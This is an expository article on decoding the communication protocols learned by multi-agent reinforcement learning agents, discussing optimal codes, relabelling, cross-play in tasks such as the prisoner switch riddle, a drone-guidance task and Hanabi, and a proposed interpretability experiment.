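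### Which facts count?

In the switch riddle, the light has to show whether one or two prisoners have visited. In multi-step MNIST, each agent has to identify one of ten digits. An analyst can list these possibilities and check the message for each one.

The list has to contain the right facts, and these may differ from what the sender observes. Chauhan and Bera prove a theorem about this. When the limit on the channel restricts what the agents can achieve, an optimal message satisfies

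I(H; M | Ψ, U) = 0

Here I is mutual information, H is the sender's history, M is the message and U is any randomness that the agents share. Ψ is a summary of H that records what H implies about the receiver's history and how much each possible response would earn. The equation means that for someone who knows Ψ, the message gives no further information about what the sender saw.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the message contained detail beyond Ψ. The sender could then ignore that detail and choose at random among the messages it uses for the same Ψ, with the same frequencies as before. The receiver would do just as well, but the messages would use less of the channel's capacity, so the original protocol was wasting some of it.

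In colour-digit MNIST, for example, the best message includes only the digit's parity and leaves out everything else the sender sees. In a numerical example from Chauhan and Bera, the code that reproduces the sender's observation most accurately gets a reward of 0.906, while the best code gets 1. Communication can add at most 0.2 to the reward in that example, so the accurate code misses 47 per cent of the possible gain. This percentage would be different in another task.

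Chauhan and Bera used a language model to help with their proofs and checked the results by exhaustive calculation on small examples. The theorem covers only optimal protocols. Trained agents may send something else even when there are few facts to convey, as Chauhan and Bera's drone task shows.

### Too few signals, or too many

When a channel has fewer signals than there are facts to communicate, some facts have to share a signal. With four prisoners, for example, the light has only two positions for three cases, and there is more than one reasonable way to group the cases.

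More signals don't always make the code easier to predict. Chauhan and Bera worked through every possible protocol for a small task and counted the best ones, treating relabellings as the same code:

| Signals | Highest possible value | Different best codes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.950 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1 |

With two or four signals, an analyst who knew the rules of the task could work out an optimal team's protocol, except for which signal carries which meaning. With three signals, the analyst could narrow the protocol only to two possibilities, again leaving aside which signal carries which meaning.

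Ties like this come from symmetry in the task. Suppose a goal lies to the north, south, east or west, and the sender has only three signals, so two directions have to share one. If combining north with east lowers the team's reward as much as combining south with west, both codes are equally good, and no renaming of the signals turns one into the other.

When agents have spare signals, such as the six extra codewords in multi-step MNIST, they may use more than one signal for the same fact. The analyst then has to find out whether those signals differ in meaning.

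### Discrete messages, one sender and no other source

Discrete messages from a single sender make a protocol easier to tabulate, but neither feature is essential. Vanneste and colleagues decoded the messages of agents that sent real numbers and received the average of two messages, which was possible because there were only eight possible inputs and the task lasted a single step. CommNet's cars also receive averages of real-valued vectors, but they communicate far more information over many steps, and their vectors are still mostly undeciphered.

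Discrete messages may also contain nothing useful to decode. Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, trained two agents to occupy two different goals on a 6 × 6 grid. Both agents could see the whole grid, and each sent the other a one-bit message at every step. Agent 1 moved up 13.5 per cent of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5 per cent of the time after receiving a 1.

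Hill and colleagues conclude that the agents actively use the messages, but the agents don't seem to depend on them much. When the researchers replaced every message with a 0, the success rate fell only from 89.4 to 88.6 per cent in the first version, and from 31.9 to 30.3 per cent in the version with restricted vision. Both agents see the same grid in the first version, so one agent's bit could be correlated with the other's next move even if the other ignored it.

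Chauhan and Bera found a clearer case, in which two simulated humanoids carry a box by fixed handles and only one of them knows which of four zones is the target. Teams with a communication channel always succeeded, but teams without one succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, because each humanoid can feel through the handles where its partner is going. With a two-bit channel, the one sender has four possible signals for the four zones. Even if those signals identified the zones perfectly, the receiver would not need them to do the task.

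The list therefore needs a sixth condition: the receiver can't get the information any other way. The switch riddle meets it, since a prisoner in a cell learns nothing about who has visited the interrogation room.

### When good codes differ only in their labels

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes a game in which the best codes differ only in their labels. An agent called Alice sees a cat or a dog and can signal to Bob with a light bulb. Bob guesses which animal it is, and the team scores 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. When Alice from one of ten separate training runs was paired with Bob from another, they scored +10 in about half the cases and −10 in the rest. Each team had chosen one of two codes, so an analyst who had decoded one team's code would need only one observation to decode any other team's.

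Separate training runs can settle on different codes even without neural networks. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), the algorithm counterfactual regret minimisation learned a tiny signalling game 30 times from different random starting points. The runs settled on different conventions, and agents from different runs failed to coordinate when paired.

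Chauhan and Bera prove another theorem about when all the optimal protocols are relabellings of one another. Its main conditions are that:

- the channel is too narrow for the team to earn the highest possible reward;
- the tasks are varied enough that giving two different meanings the same signal always costs something;
- no two codes that group the facts differently earn exactly the same reward.

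The last condition is important because if no two groupings tie, only one can be best. The task with three signals breaks this condition, so it has two best codes.

The theorem is more informative about what counts as a relabelling. Agents can change the meaning of a signal according to anything they all know, such as the day. In this broader sense, the 16 equivalent codes for the three-prisoner riddle are all relabellings of one another. But if a relabelling had to swap "on" and "off" on every day at once, the codes would form eight separate pairs, and an analyst might think that the agents had discovered eight different protocols. (The riddle doesn't meet the first condition, because one bit is enough for the best possible reward, but the conclusion holds anyway.)

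Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't cover agents that are only nearly optimal. For those agents, the margin matters, meaning the difference in reward between the best code and the next-best code that is not a relabelling of it. In the hats riddle, a team whose first prisoner answers at random loses 20 per cent of the best reward with three prisoners, but only 4.3 per cent with twelve. If training stops a few per cent short of the maximum reward, a team of twelve could be using parity or something quite different.

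The fifth condition should therefore cover every code that scores about as well as the trained agents do. An analyst can infer the agents' code from a unique best code only if the best code outscores the second-best by more than it outscores the agents.

### Twenty-five teams with private codes

Chauhan and Bera's drone task, in which a drone guides a ground vehicle to a goal in one of four sectors, meets the first four conditions and the sixth. The sector centres are 1.9 metres from the middle, and the vehicle can't sense the goal from more than 0.7 metres away. An episode lasts four seconds. A scripted vehicle that drove to one sector without messages never reached another sector in time, and it succeeded in 24 per cent of episodes. At every step the drone sends one of four codes, so it could use one for each sector.

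Chauhan and Bera trained 25 teams to see whether they did this. They recorded 48 episodes per team and measured how much the code helped to predict various facts, compared with always guessing the most common answer:

| What the code might indicate | Improvement in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The goal's sector | 17.6 |
| The direction in which the vehicle needs to steer, in four ranges | 16.7 |
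| Whether it needs to turn left or right | 5.8 |
| The distance to the goal, in four ranges | 2.1 |
| The time elapsed, in four ranges | 1.1 |
| Whether the vehicle already faces the right way | 0.3 |

All but the last were statistically significant. The sector and the steering direction can call for different messages. If the goal is to the east and the vehicle faces north, a sector code uses "east" for the whole episode, whereas a steering code uses "right" until the vehicle has turned and then "straight on". Chauhan and Bera conclude that the learned code mixes the two, which fits their first theorem, because the receiver needs to decide how to steer.

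The table doesn't show how the code combines them. Sector and steering direction are related, so the first two figures partly measure the same thing. Chauhan and Bera don't report how well the code predicts the two together. In a separate test, guessing the most likely sector from a team's own code was right 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 44.5 per cent for always guessing the most common sector. The vehicles reached the goal in 98.0 per cent of episodes, so they clearly extracted more information from the messages than this decoder did. A vehicle might combine several messages, or interpret each one according to its own position.

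Chauhan and Bera then tested cross-play, pairing the drone from one team with the vehicle from another. Success averaged 14.4 per cent over all 600 pairings, which is lower than labelling differences alone would produce. If every team used one code per sector, two teams would agree on one sector in four on average, so about 25 per cent of episodes should succeed. In that case, the right relabelling would also restore nearly all of the lost success.

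The relabellings that the researchers tried restored little of it. (The last column follows from their other figures.)

| Change to the messages | Share of the gap closed | Resulting success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 14% |
| Shuffled relabelling, as a control | 8.6% | 22% |
| Separate relabelling for each of four contexts | 14.7% | 27% |
| One relabelling throughout | 17.3% | 29% |

The shuffled version also helped a little, possibly because it produced codes that the receiver had received more often, so most of the small improvement from the real relabellings may not come from matching meanings.

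According to the theorem, separate relabellings should work at least as well as a single one, but they did slightly worse. Chauhan and Bera attribute this to a lack of data. Most episodes ended before reaching the later contexts, so the four contexts contained on average about 1,270, 485, 9 and 2 steps, and the relabellings for the last two were little more than guesses. The researchers therefore say that this task can't properly test the theorem, which in any case concerns exactly optimal protocols.

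Their failure to find a good relabelling also does not prove that none exists. They estimated relabellings from recorded messages, but there are only 24 ways to swap four codes, so an experimenter could try every one on all 600 pairings in 14,400 tests. A relabelling that varied with the vehicle's position and heading might do better still, although it would be more of a translation than a change of labels.

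When Chauhan and Bera applied one team's decoder to another team's messages, it identified the sector only 27.1 per cent of the time. Relabelling raised its accuracy to 41.6 per cent, still worse than always guessing the most common sector.

A decoding from one training run describes only one team, unless there is a separate reason to extend it to others. In the three-prisoner riddle, the decoding applies to every team that earns the maximum reward, because all such teams must use the same code apart from labels. The digit table for multi-step MNIST can't be assumed to apply to other teams, since billions of other codes would earn the same reward. In the drone task, an analyst would have to decode each team separately.

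Cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs, is an easy first check. If the agents can communicate, either directly or after their symbols are relabelled, one decoding can probably serve for all the runs. If they can't, researchers should report how many runs they decoded and how they chose them, because a single easily read run could mislead readers. In Kaszyński's experiment, for example, only 43 of 80 runs assigned one property to each symbol.

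### Hanabi

The card game Hanabi is a much larger test. Each player sees the other players' cards but not their own, and the team tries to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use one of the team's limited hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. With two players there are about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of starting hands, too many to list.

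A hint has a literal meaning, such as "these two cards are red", but agents can also give it a second meaning by convention. In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018) trained an agent that averaged 24.17 points. After a hint of "red" or "yellow", the partner played its newest card more than 80 per cent of the time. They estimate that about 40 per cent of the information the agents exchanged came from conventions.

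An action-response table, which lists how often each action by one agent is followed by each action from its partner, can reveal such conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) used these tables to compare agents from separate training runs. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another run took the hint to mean "play your second card". Both agents were trained with the Simplified Action Decoder, a method in which agents train only with their own partners. Agents trained this way averaged 23.97 points with those partners and 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other runs. Adding other-play, the method the paper proposed, raised the cross-play score to 15.32.

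The training method can make conventions more uniform. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that the Rainbow training method produced nearly the same strategy in every run, with agents mostly using rank hints to show that the newest card was playable. Other-play randomly swaps the colours each agent sees in training, so the agents can't give a particular colour, such as red, a private meaning. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), these agents tend to hint a playable card's rank, and the partner often plays it without knowing its colour. But one other-play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that swapping colours can't prevent.

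Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret a partner's earlier moves as if an agreed starting policy had produced them. After four rounds of this training, agents averaged 24.10 points with partners from their own run and 23.76 with partners from other runs, so a protocol decoded from one run would probably apply to the others.

Much of the protocol that the Bayesian Action Decoder learned is still undecoded. David Wu, who wrote a rule-based Hanabi program, studied some of its games for Foerster and colleagues. He couldn't work out the exact rules for the order in which the agents play several hinted cards, or the "dictionary of hints" for discarding older cards. He also found hints about cards that would become playable only later. An action-response table can easily miss these hints because it records only the partner's next move.

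### Inside the networks

All these decodings rely on recorded messages and actions. A brief search found no study that examines a small trained agent's weights or circuits to trace how it computes or uses a message.

In their 2025 review, Poupart and colleagues consider learned messages harder to interpret than conversations in natural language, and suggest that the analysis "might be reduced to finding patterns". Another option is to align the internal representations of different agents and look for similar messages. Chauhan and Bera's attempts to align the drone teams' codes recovered little, which is a reason for caution about this approach. Poupart and colleagues also propose causal interventions, but only as future work.

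Interpretability methods can produce illusions, and there is usually no correct explanation to compare their results with. The three-prisoner riddle is unusual because the correct rule is known for most situations. If the light is on on day four, a prisoner who has been in the room before should leave it on, while a newcomer should tell the warden that all three have now visited.

An experimenter could run the network on both histories, record its hidden state just before the visit on day four, and copy a few numbers from the newcomer's hidden state into the other prisoner's. If that prisoner then told the warden, and copying other numbers had no such effect, the few copied numbers would probably hold the memory of an earlier visit. The same method could locate the memory of the day, because a returning prisoner turns the light off on day two but leaves it alone on day three. Repeating the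 experiment on several trained teams would show whether agents that use the same code also compute it in the same way.
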